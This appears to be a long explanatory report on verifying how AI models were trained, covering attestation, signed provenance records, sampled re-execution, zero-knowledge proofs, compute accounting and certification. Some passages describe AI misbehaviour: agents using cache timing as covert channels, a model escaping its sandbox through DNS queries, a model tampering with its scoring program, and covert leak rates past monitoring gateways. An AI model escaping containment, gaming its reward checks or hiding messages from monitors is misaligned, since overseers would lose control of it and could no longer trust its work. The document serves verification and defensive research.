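Attestation also does little to constrain a developer's own agents. Encrypting memory doesn't hide how long an access takes, so agents could still use the processor's cache as a covert channel. They could also misuse any shared service they have permission to reach.

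Attested hardware is least convincing when the suspected party owns the machines. In a pooled run like Agora's, every contributor has the physical access and control of the operating system that the TEE.fail attack requires. A government that lends secure capacity to companies has the same access and control, so attestation alone shouldn't reassure a company that fears the government will take its weights.

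A developer that trains in its own data centre has physical access to the hardware, so it could forge the attestation meant to support its claims to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that absolute protection against tampering is out of reach, and that such checks can realistically aim only for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. That would require seals and inspectors in addition to signatures, or chips built specifically for verification.

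A developer with very valuable weights has good reason to use both a dedicated cluster and attestation. Attestation can keep the cluster's administrators from reading the weights or changing the training program unnoticed, which physical separation doesn't do. The cluster makes attestation more reliable because guards can keep interposers out, and because the verifier can refuse any processor outside the building, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless.

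## How can a finished model be traced to its training run?

A chip's signed attestation describes the machine at the moment of signing. A customer usually receives the model weeks or months later, as files of numbers called weights, and can't tell from the weights which data or program produced them. Repeating the training wouldn't settle the question. According to the product page for Mithril Security's *AICert*, a tool for tracing models, randomness in the software and hardware gives slightly different weights each time, even when the whole procedure is public. Somebody therefore has to record the model's provenance during training.

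### Building the record

Suppose a company wants to show a hospital how it adapted an existing language model to answer medical questions. The company used fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset.

The company first hashes everything that goes into the run. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose recording the datasets, the training scripts, the container image and library versions, and settings such as the batch size and random seeds. They also list the type of accelerator, the start and end times, and the sampling policy, which determines which data the model sees and how often. Data order can matter too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by reordering its training data. C2PA began as a standard for showing where photos and videos came from and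 now also covers datasets and models.

When training ends, the company hashes the weights and puts all the hashes into one statement, claiming that these weights came from these inputs. Tan and colleagues would write the statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed records of each step in making software. They would attach it to the hash of the weights rather than to the file name, because anyone can give a different model the same name.

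The company then signs the statement and enters it in a public log that only accepts additions. It could use Sigstore, a service that issues signing credentials and keeps such a log. A common design hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. If someone alters an old record, the root changes, and anyone who kept the earlier root can detect the change. This makes it hard for the company to replace its record quietly after a complaint. Proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

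Before using the model, the hospital hashes the weights it received, compares the result with the statement, and checks the signature and the log entry. Tan and colleagues would automate this in a "promotion gate" that allows, quarantines or blocks a model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public website, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the file then starts unexpected programs in a sandbox test, the gate can block it.

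One record rarely covers a model's whole history. Under C2PA, the ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the new dataset, and those of a checkpoint are the previous checkpoint and the training data. If each record contains the hashes of the records before it, a hospital using the model can follow the chain back to the earliest record.

### What happens when one file changes

Real records use a hash function such as SHA-256, whose results are 256 bits long. A toy hash with much smaller numbers can show the principle. It starts at zero. For each number in a file, it multiplies the running result by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009.

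For a file containing 5, 9 and 14, the calculation starts with 5, then gives 5 × 31 + 9 = 164, and finally 164 × 31 + 14 = 5,098, which leaves a remainder of 53. If the company has three data files, it can put their hashes through the same procedure to get one hash for the whole dataset.

| | File A | File B | File C | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents during training | 12, 7, 30 | 5, 9, 14 | 21, 3, 8 | |
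| Hash in the signed record | 680 | 53 | 102 | 384 |
| Hash after someone changes the 9 to an 8 | 680 | 22 | 102 | 432 |

A hospital that received the changed files would calculate 432, find 384 in the record, and know that these were not the files the company had listed. It could tell from the separate hashes that file B had changed, but not who changed it or whether the change made the model worse. If the company edited the record to match, the signature on the record would no longer be valid. The company could sign a new record, but the old one would still be in the log.

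The toy hash has only 1,009 possible results, so a forger could easily find another file with the same result. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

The dataset and the weights have separate hashes, and no calculation connects the dataset's hash to the weights. The only link is the signed statement that training on the dataset produced the weights.

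Hashing takes little time compared with training. At one gigabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes, and several processors could share the work. Very large datasets are harder to hash because training programs often read them in random order. *PAL*M* (2026) uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the items come in, so a program can update it as it reads. Because the hash ignores order, a developer worried about the ordering attack would have to record the order separately. *PAL*M*'s prototype uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100.

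### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so its owner can quickly check whether the program contains, say, a library with a newly discovered flaw. A bill of materials for an AI model adds the datasets, the base model and the training settings. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI.

A common format lets a hospital's software read lists from many suppliers, but it doesn't make the lists accurate. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed format that relies on information the developer enters by hand. A tool called ALOHA compiles the list after training from the model's public description on Hugging Face, so it repeats any mistakes there. Adoption is also limited, and *AIBoMGen* cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar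 with software bills of materials.

### Four designs for recording a run

The most important difference between the available designs is who observes the training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) places a recording program in the same trusted execution environment as the training job. AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, is a training service that records every job its users submit. AICert uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores and signs measurements. Tan and colleagues' proposal focuses on checking records and leaves the recording to whoever runs the training.

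| Design | Who observes | Who signs | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | A program in protected memory | The protected environment, with its own key | Supply mislabelled data; forge the record with physical access to the machine |
| AIBoMGen | The training service | The service | Upload poisoned data, or a base model with a hidden history |
| AICert | Measured software on a rented machine | The TPM | Supply harmful data under a correct hash |
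| Pipeline proposal | The developer's own tools | The developer | Sign a false record |

Atlas, from Intel Labs, runs its recording program in a separate container beside the training job. The program hashes the input and output files, tracks changes to the settings and weights, and sends signed records to a modified version of Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Recording added less than 8% to the training time, and reusing earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary.

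The Atlas prototype does not yet fully cover GPUs, where most training takes place, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. They also treat physical attacks as out of scope, and because the prototype relies on Intel's TDX, it is open to one such attack, TEE.fail.

AIBoMGen doesn't need special hardware, but it greatly restricts what users can do. They upload a dataset, a model and some settings, and get back a trained model with a signed bill of materials. They can't run their own code, because it could bypass the recording or falsify the result. The service uses TensorFlow, an open-source library, and supports only a few fixed kinds of training, such as training a model to sort images into categories.

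Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds however long the training lasted, which was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of a job lasting almost four minutes. They report that the service reliably detected changes to the files it had recorded, but it accepts poisoned data as long as the files are valid. A program hidden in an uploaded model might also escape its container, and anyone who stole the service's single signing key could sign anything.

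The four-minute job is tiny. A frontier team that rewrites its code every day couldn't work under these rules, but they are much easier to accept for routine jobs. Vandendriessche and colleagues present AIBoMGen as an example for other services to copy rather than a finished product, and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

The pipeline proposal has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to recreate the malicious package attack on PyTorch, and to test their gate on harmful model files from Hugging Face and on models with backdoors. They also want to measure delays and false alarms. They acknowledge that scanning a model's files can't reliably find a subtle backdoor, so the gate might let through a dangerous model whose paperwork is in order.

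### AICert's promises and its present state

AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it with a prepared operating system, which the TPM measures. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the system then adds the hashes of the inputs to a TPM register, builds a container with everything the job needs, and runs the fine-tuning program Axolotl. The TPM signs the final record. Unlike the protected environment in Atlas, a TPM doesn't encrypt the memory used for training.

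The user has to specify exact versions of the base model and dataset. In the sample configuration, these are a model with 1.1 billion weights and a small set of instructions. The container has no outside connection during training, so the job can't fetch an unlisted dataset. However, the host's firewall still allows DNS queries, the kind of route that OpenAI's model used to escape in September.

AICert can establish which file was used in training, but someone still has to read the file to see whether it contains copyrighted text. The product page says the tool can "prove absence of copyrighted data for training", but the project's own instructions, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), say it doesn't audit the data or code. The instructions also list "no slowdown" as a feature without giving measurements. The product page says teams can bring their own training code, but the working version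 runs only Axolotl. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* calls the tool a proof of concept for fine-tuning that the company hoped to extend to full training.

That extension now looks unlikely. A May 2025 copy of the project's public data shows that its code last changed on 25 June 2024. The startup news site Sifted reports that H Company, a French developer of AI agents, bought Mithril in the second half of 2024. By then Mithril had shifted its focus to LaVague, a tool for building web agents, according to French Tech Journal's *La Machine 29* (2025).

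RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still listed AICert as under development in August 2025. But RAND's warning against using it in production closely follows Mithril's wording, so the report is weak evidence that anyone was still working on AICert. AICert is a useful demonstration of the idea, but a company that needs a provenance record today shouldn't depend on it.

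### An authentic record can still be false

If the company did train its medical model on patient records, it could save them in a file called "licensed medical text", hash the file and sign the statement. The hospital would find a valid signature, matching hashes and an entry in the public log, even though the description of the data was false.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key made a claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true or complete. The signer's identity is also only as certain as the company's control of its key. An intruder with a stolen account, or an AI agent with permission to publish models, could sign a record that passes every check.

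Omissions are even easier to hide than false descriptions. If the company trains on a fourth data file and leaves it off the list, the hash checks won't reveal it, because nobody can check a file they don't know about. The hospital could at least discover a mislabelled file by asking to read it, although the company might refuse for commercial or privacy reasons.

The developer's own record is still useful. Many problems with training data are mistakes or outside attacks, such as an old version of a dataset, a swapped checkpoint or a package that someone altered on the way to the cluster, and an honest developer can catch these by comparing hashes. Signing the record also makes dishonesty riskier. If a former employee later produced the real training files, the company would have trouble denying that it had made claims about the data.

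### Taking the record out of the developer's hands

Having the training service or secure hardware write the record solves part of the problem, because the record then comes from a party with less reason to lie than the developer. AIBoMGen, for example, hashes every file it trains on, so a developer can't leave a file off the list without breaking into the service. The developer also can't claim that the run produced a different set of weights.

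But the service would hash the file called "licensed medical text" just as accurately as a correctly labeled file. Somebody would have to inspect the contents, perhaps an auditor who signs a separate statement about that exact hash. If the hospital trusted the auditor, it could then trust the description without seeing the data. The inspection wouldn't catch everything, because a developer could train another model on the patient records and submit that model's text as new data.

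The company could also use the base model to get around an honest observer. It could train the model on patient records elsewhere, upload it to AIBoMGen, and fine-tune it briefly on harmless data. The fine-tuning record would be correct, and it would include the base model's hash, but it would not show how that model was made. Vandendriessche and colleagues have not yet added a way to link records into a chain. A hospital could require training records back to the first weights, but it would then have to reject many existing models.

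Training code creates a similar problem because it can contain data or behave differently for certain files, so the observer has to restrict the code or somebody has to read it. AIBoMGen and AICert avoid this problem by running only fixed programs. Atlas is meant to work with many kinds of training program, so its users need a list of approved code and someone to maintain that list.

A hospital that uses the model over the internet never receives the weights, so it can't hash them. The company could keep a perfect record for one model and answer the hospital's questions with another. Detecting such a switch would require an attestation from the machine that runs the finished model, including the hash of the weights it loaded.

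Long training runs would make the records much more complicated. The tests of Atlas and AIBoMGen used small jobs, and AICert's default setup is a single rented machine. If a 22-day run saved a checkpoint every two and a quarter hours, as Lablup's cluster did, its chain would have about 235 links, and each restart would have to continue from the right checkpoint. That still seems manageable for software.

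Reinforcement learning runs are harder to trace because much of the training data doesn't exist when the run begins. A full record for Beam would have to cover more than 100 million attempts, the sandbox images, and the program that scored the attempts. Hashing the scoring program again during the run could also reveal whether the model had tampered with it.

Independence is the hardest condition for a frontier developer to meet. A company that rents machines can let the cloud provider run the recording service. If the company owns the data centre, it would also own the recording service, whose signature would then be little better evidence than the company's own claim. Secure hardware doesn't fully solve this, because the company might be able to forge attestations from its own machines. A regulator that suspects the company would need to check the record against the computation itself,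 for example by re-running parts of the training or asking for a cryptographic proof.

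## Can an outsider check a training record without trusting the developer?

The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat some of the training and see whether it produces the weights in the record. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost about as much as the run itself, so the verifier repeats a random sample. The developer has to finalize its record before the sample is chosen, or it could adjust the record to suit the sample.

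Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind for governments in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). That year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure a developer uses to convince a verifier which data produced a model.

### Repeating a sample of the run

Before training, the developer (the prover) hashes the starting weights, the dataset, the training program and the random seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices. The prover gives these hashes to the verifier. Cryptographers call this a commitment because it binds the prover to these inputs without revealing them.

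The prover then divides the run into segments. At the end of each segment, it saves a checkpoint and immediately sends the checkpoint's hash to the verifier. The checkpoint has to include the weights, the program's place in the data, and the running averages the program uses to decide how far to change each weight.

Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random. For each one, the prover supplies the opening checkpoint and the data. Trusted machines check these files against the hashes, repeat the training and compare the result with the closing checkpoint. Each closing checkpoint is also the opening checkpoint of the next segment, so the prover can't replace the model between segments.

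If the developer has falsified a share f of the segments, a check of one random segment misses the falsification with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent checks find at least one false segment is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of segments falsified | Chance of detection with 299 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
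| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

Random checks can usually expose a large lie, such as a developer leaving out a tenth of its training, but they will probably miss a backdoor planted in one segment out of 10,000. A verifier worried about backdoors could also check segments where the weights changed by an unusual amount, although a careful attacker would try to keep the change small.

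The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the verifier repeats much less training when the segments are short. With 10,000 segments, 299 checks repeat about 3% of the training. With only about 235 checkpoints, the verifier would have to repeat most of the segments.

However, shorter segments need more storage because the prover has to save more copies of the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill 8.1 petabytes, more than eight times what Lablup's cluster held at its fullest. The prover could keep only recent copies if the verifier checked the segments during the run instead of afterwards.

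The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false segment. A prover might defeat the check by inventing data that makes the training produce the claimed result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists tests for such data and code among the unsolved problems. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had suggested one test, which uses the fact that a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after seeing it. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the prover says came just before it, the record is suspect.

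### Whose machines repeat the training

A company is unlikely to hand its weights to a regulator's ordinary computers, and a government would be even less willing to give them to a rival government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a data centre that all parties believe is secure enough to re-run computations without leaking them. They call it "a tall order", and most of the other methods they cover also need years of research before they can be used.

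*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that is meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. The prover and the verifier each provide machines that they trust themselves, both sets repeat the work, and the two sides cross-check the results. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the only parts that both sides have to trust are simple analogue ones that they can inspect. Physical monitoring has to prevent the verifier's machines from sending the model's weights back to the verifier.

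### When honest machines disagree

Two machines that both run training correctly can get different weights from the same data and program, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

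In ordinary training, the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on which of its parallel calculations finishes first, and a different order can change the rounded result slightly. These differences feed into the next step and can grow over a long segment. The verifier can accept results that are close enough, but this gives a dishonest prover some room to change the weights unnoticed.

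The alternative is to force every machine to add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), report that exact repeatability added 1.6% to 8.2% to the time needed to train a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Most of the delay came from one part of the calculation, which ran 23% to 82% slower, with larger slowdowns for longer texts. The overall slowdown could be much larger when several GPUs share the work of each layer, as they often do for larger models. The existing repeatable settings for that arrangement cut the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes a custom program to solve this, but it still has to be written.

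One objection is that the developer has to slow down all of its training so that a verifier can repeat a few per cent of it. A slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run. If the verifier also wants to know what else the cluster did, even small experiments that nobody would otherwise repeat have to run in the slower, repeatable mode. Engineers would also have to give up faster programs whose results vary from run to run.

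The burden may shrink, because DeepSeek has published programs for exactly repeatable calculations in one of its large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having "supposedly minimal performance overhead". But the verifier would still need the same type of chip as the prover, or software that imitates it exactly, because different GPUs round and add in different ways.

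Hardware faults also complicate exact comparison. Large clusters suffer roughly one silent error, a wrong result that the hardware doesn't flag, every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of them. If each error fell in a different segment of a 10,000-segment run, 1% to 10% of an honest developer's segments would fail, and 299 checks would produce about 3 to 30 false alarms. The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud, and a dishonest developer could blame its changes on faulty chips.

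### Proving the calculation instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. A verifier who checked a training run this way would not need a trusted data centre, because they would never receive the weights or the data.

A verifier can check some calculations without redoing them, as a simple test for matrix multiplication shows. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the prover had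 changed the 50 to 51, the claim would have failed, because C would have given 145 instead of 143.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. A zero-knowledge system applies related tests to numbers that the prover has committed to but keeps hidden. For operations other than addition and multiplication, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct results.

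In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For an original matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it might train 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues still had to prove that the calculations through the whole model were done correctly, because the changes to the small matrices depend on those calculations.

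The tests used models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 GPU. For the slowest model, proving one training step on a single example took 249 seconds, and making the cryptographic commitments took another 554 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 examples processed one at a time would keep the GPU busy for about three months. Checking the proof took less than four seconds, so a hospital could easily do it, but the company adapting the model would need a good reason to pay for producing the proof.

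Proofs can also cover the choice of data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) simulated a rule that at most 5% of the training examples could carry a medical label. An auditor could confirm the total without seeing any examples, but the proof would not detect a mislabelled patient record.

Baker and colleagues estimate that using the older methods to prove every calculation in frontier pretraining would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. These methods also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

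Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to its procedure before training and to intermediate results at every step. An auditor's device on the cables between hosts hashes the messages they exchange. Without these hashes, the developer could invent a consistent record of training that never took place. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs and proves that randomly chosen numbers match both the commitments and the messages.

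The proof would also include a running total of operations. A developer that had promised to stay below 10²⁵ operations could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the declared run over that limit.

| | Fine-tuning system | Frontier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Measured on one GPU | Mostly estimates |
| Model | 3 to 13 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
| What the developer proves | One step on one example | Randomly chosen parts of a pretraining run |
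| Time to make a proof | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | About 7 hours for a whole step on 1,024 GPUs, at an assumed proving speed |
| Extra cost during training | Every step needs its own proof | 2% to 10% |

The repeatability overhead on the 7-billion-weight model is one of the few measured figures behind the frontier proposal. Hashing the intermediate results added another 1.6% to 3.3% in the existing version, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to reduce that addition to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

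For each large matrix, the auditor would check 4,605 numbers. If at least 1% of the numbers in the matrix were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 10²⁰ at most. But if only one in a million were wrong, the auditor would notice less than 0.5% of the time. The same limit applies to checking training steps. Proving a whole step could take hours, so the auditor could prove relatively few of them and could miss errors that affect only a small share of the run.

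Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. They also list thirteen open problems, one of which could make the design unworkable. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights, for a full language model in the number format GPUs use. The first target is a model with only a million weights. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, so it excludes much of current frontier training.

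### Accounting for every machine-hour

Even a perfect proof of one training run doesn't rule out a second, secret run on the same cluster. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the declared workloads with the cluster's total capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that records what each chip was doing. The verifier checks the entries, then calculates whether the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

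Reflection's other use of Beam's cluster took up to 10,400 GPU-days. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, that would be about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 4% of the EU's threshold. The verifier could therefore rule out a second model above the threshold without knowing what the work was. But the same amount of computing could have trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 7.5 trillion tokens, and 28 gaps of this size would together exceed the threshold.

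A developer could also hide work by understating how fast its declared job ran. Suppose it claims that the job used 30% of the chips' peak speed when it actually used 40%. The job would have finished in three quarters of the declared time, leaving a quarter of the cluster's time for something else. To detect this, the verifier needs a good estimate of how fast the job could have run. Power meters can help show how busy the machines were, but Baker and colleagues list both the estimates and suitable sensors as work still to be done.

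Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the type of computing work from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it. In the forum discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one commenter argued that rough classification is still worth having soon, because an early warning system only has to raise suspicion. That seems reasonable only if suspicion leads to an inspection rather than straight to a penalty.

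Accounting is much easier on a dedicated cluster. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. In 100 days, it can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If one training run accounts for 95% of that time, the verifier has one program and one chain of checkpoints to check. The remaining 5% is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to reach the EU's threshold.

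If the same accelerators serve twenty customers, the verifier has to understand many programs, and each customer has to let it rerun confidential work. If customers with 35% of the machine time refuse, about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. That is enough for a run above the threshold, so the verifier can't rule out a secret one, even if the customers have good reasons to refuse.

A dedicated pretraining cluster has few declared inputs (data and code) and outputs (logs and checkpoints), so the verifier can ask about anything else that enters or leaves it. Much of this advantage disappears if the cluster also runs millions of sandboxes that fetch packages and web pages.

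None of this reveals a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues would therefore add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need the least new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and whether they stay loyal. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

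### Limiting links and enclosing chips

A verifier could limit what a group of chips can do instead of finding out what it did. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to other groups. The slow link would carry the text of a finished model's answers, but not the much larger updates that groups must exchange to train a model together.

If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, sending the text would take about one megabyte per second. If bandwidth were limited to ten megabytes per second, each exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than five and a half hours. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step.

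The margin is smaller if the developer uses low-communication training. If it compressed the updates to a quarter of their size and exchanged them only every 500 steps, each exchange would take about 1.4 hours. At ten seconds per step, the 500 steps would take about as long, so training might be practical. The verifier would have to set the limit close to what the text requires and lower it as training methods improve.

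This method probably needs only small changes to existing equipment, and the verifier doesn't have to see any code. But it assumes inspectors can prevent anyone from adding a cable. It also applies to machines meant to run finished models, because a large training run needs fast links.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting purpose-built verification hardware around each AI chip. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the chip and its outside connections and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure protects both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the chip's circuits.

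The guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce a limit by stopping the training run. This power makes them potentially more dangerous than an ordinary recording device, since whoever controls the rules could shut down a competitor's cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

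The enclosure would have to resist even a government that owns the chip, and every party would have to trust the factory that made it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible but expect early ones to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect newly designed verification chips to take six to ten years. Both estimates could be right, since adding a device to existing chips avoids much of the work of making new ones.

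*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes combining narrow-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. According to the report, verification of data-centre AI is possible within a few years "if serious efforts are made toward that goal".

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would monitor the data centre's boundary and leave the chips alone. Their proposed gateway hashes all traffic passing through it in either direction and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier later picks some hashes and asks the prover for the data behind them. A separate secure facility then checks whether the declared work explains that data. By the same formula as before, if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one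 false record.

A prover could try to hide messages in details of the traffic, such as connection numbers or the delay between packets. The gateway therefore replaces the numbers that a sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side helps choose the new numbers by first committing to a random number. Both then reveal and combine their numbers, so neither can control the result.

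Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without software, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The prover can use its copy to confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. Because of rounding differences, a checker has to accept slightly different answers, and a prover could use its choice among them to hide about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A prover could also leak data by pretending that machines have failed, but only about a thousand bits a day.

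Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres that serve finished models to customers. A dedicated training cluster has no customers to answer, so most of the gap in the model's answers would disappear. But the finished weights still have to leave the cluster. If the developer could freely choose the last bit of each of a trillion weights, it could hide 125 gigabytes, enough for another model with about 62 billion weights. Re-running the training exactly would remove this freedom because the committed data and program would determine every bit.

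The gateway prevents the export of large results from secret computation, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself or limit secret messages coming in. Inspectors must make sure that data can't leave another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. The researchers have simulated part of the system in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Others have built filtering hardware that fast, and the researchers think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet tested the complete design on real hardware.

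### Checking work from strangers' machines

Pooled training already uses some of these checks, because its organisers can't assume every contributor is honest. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on machines that volunteers contributed over the internet. The contributors generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems. A dishonest contributor could have used a smaller model to save money, or submitted only attempts at easy problems.

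Prime Intellect required each contributor to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with the text it generated. A validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints, allowing for small numerical differences between GPUs. Checking the text this way is much faster than generating it again, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once. Prime Intellect also set which problems each contributor received and checked for answers that stopped suspiciously early. If a contributor's work failed the checks, the company could reject it and exclude the machine.

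The validator's job was easier than a regulator's would be, because the validator had the model's weights and knew which problems it had set. Its checks also covered only the attempts, not the training that followed. When contributors train the model themselves, an organiser can check a sample of their steps. In Akgül and colleagues' simulation of a shared fine-tuning run with 200 participants, an organiser with proofs for 10% of the steps in each round had a better than 99% chance of detecting planted violations within two rounds. However, a contributor that falsified a single step would still have a 90% chance of going undetected.

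## Who could certify a training environment, and to what standard?

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from technical checks is good enough. A hospital cannot repeat part of a training run or judge a cryptographic proof, so it would rely on a certifier to do so. Existing schemes differ widely in what the certifier examines.

### What a certificate can cover

Some certificates cover a company's management. The certifier reads its policies, talks to staff and checks that somebody is responsible for each risk, but may not look closely at any cluster. A certificate for a facility covers the building, hosts and networks, but doesn't show that the company trained a given model there.

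A certificate for a training run would have to show that particular weights were produced with particular machines, data and code, while one for a finished model might cover its behaviour, or the rights to its training data, without covering the machines.

These differences matter to a buyer because the company selling the medical model could hold genuine certificates for its management and its data centre, yet have trained the model on a rented server elsewhere.

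| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides | Does it reach the training environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Mainly through the company's procedures |
| SOC 2 | A service company's security controls | An independent accountant, who issues a report | Only if the company includes the cluster |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US government agencies | The government, after an outside assessment | It covers the cloud service, not each training job |
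| Fairly Trained | Rights to a model's training data | Fairly Trained, a certifier | No |
| AIBoMGen and AICert | One training job | Nobody; the system signs a record | Yes, but the record is not a certificate |

AIBoMGen and AICert come closest to certifying a training run, but neither has an outside body decide whether the run met a requirement. No established scheme appears to do this for frontier training.

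Companies also choose different standards, which makes the companies hard to compare. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mixture that includes ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and RAND's own security levels.

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or supplied under a contract for training. The developer also needs a robust process for checking data suppliers' rights and recording which data it used in each model.

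The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generates its synthetic data. In principle, this closes two of the gaps in AIBoMGen's records, where a developer could hide patient data in a base model or in another model's output. But Fairly Trained reviews a written submission and may ask for more information, so a developer who lied in it could probably still get a certificate. The requirements also don't cover who else was using the hosts.

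### What the new standards require of shared hardware

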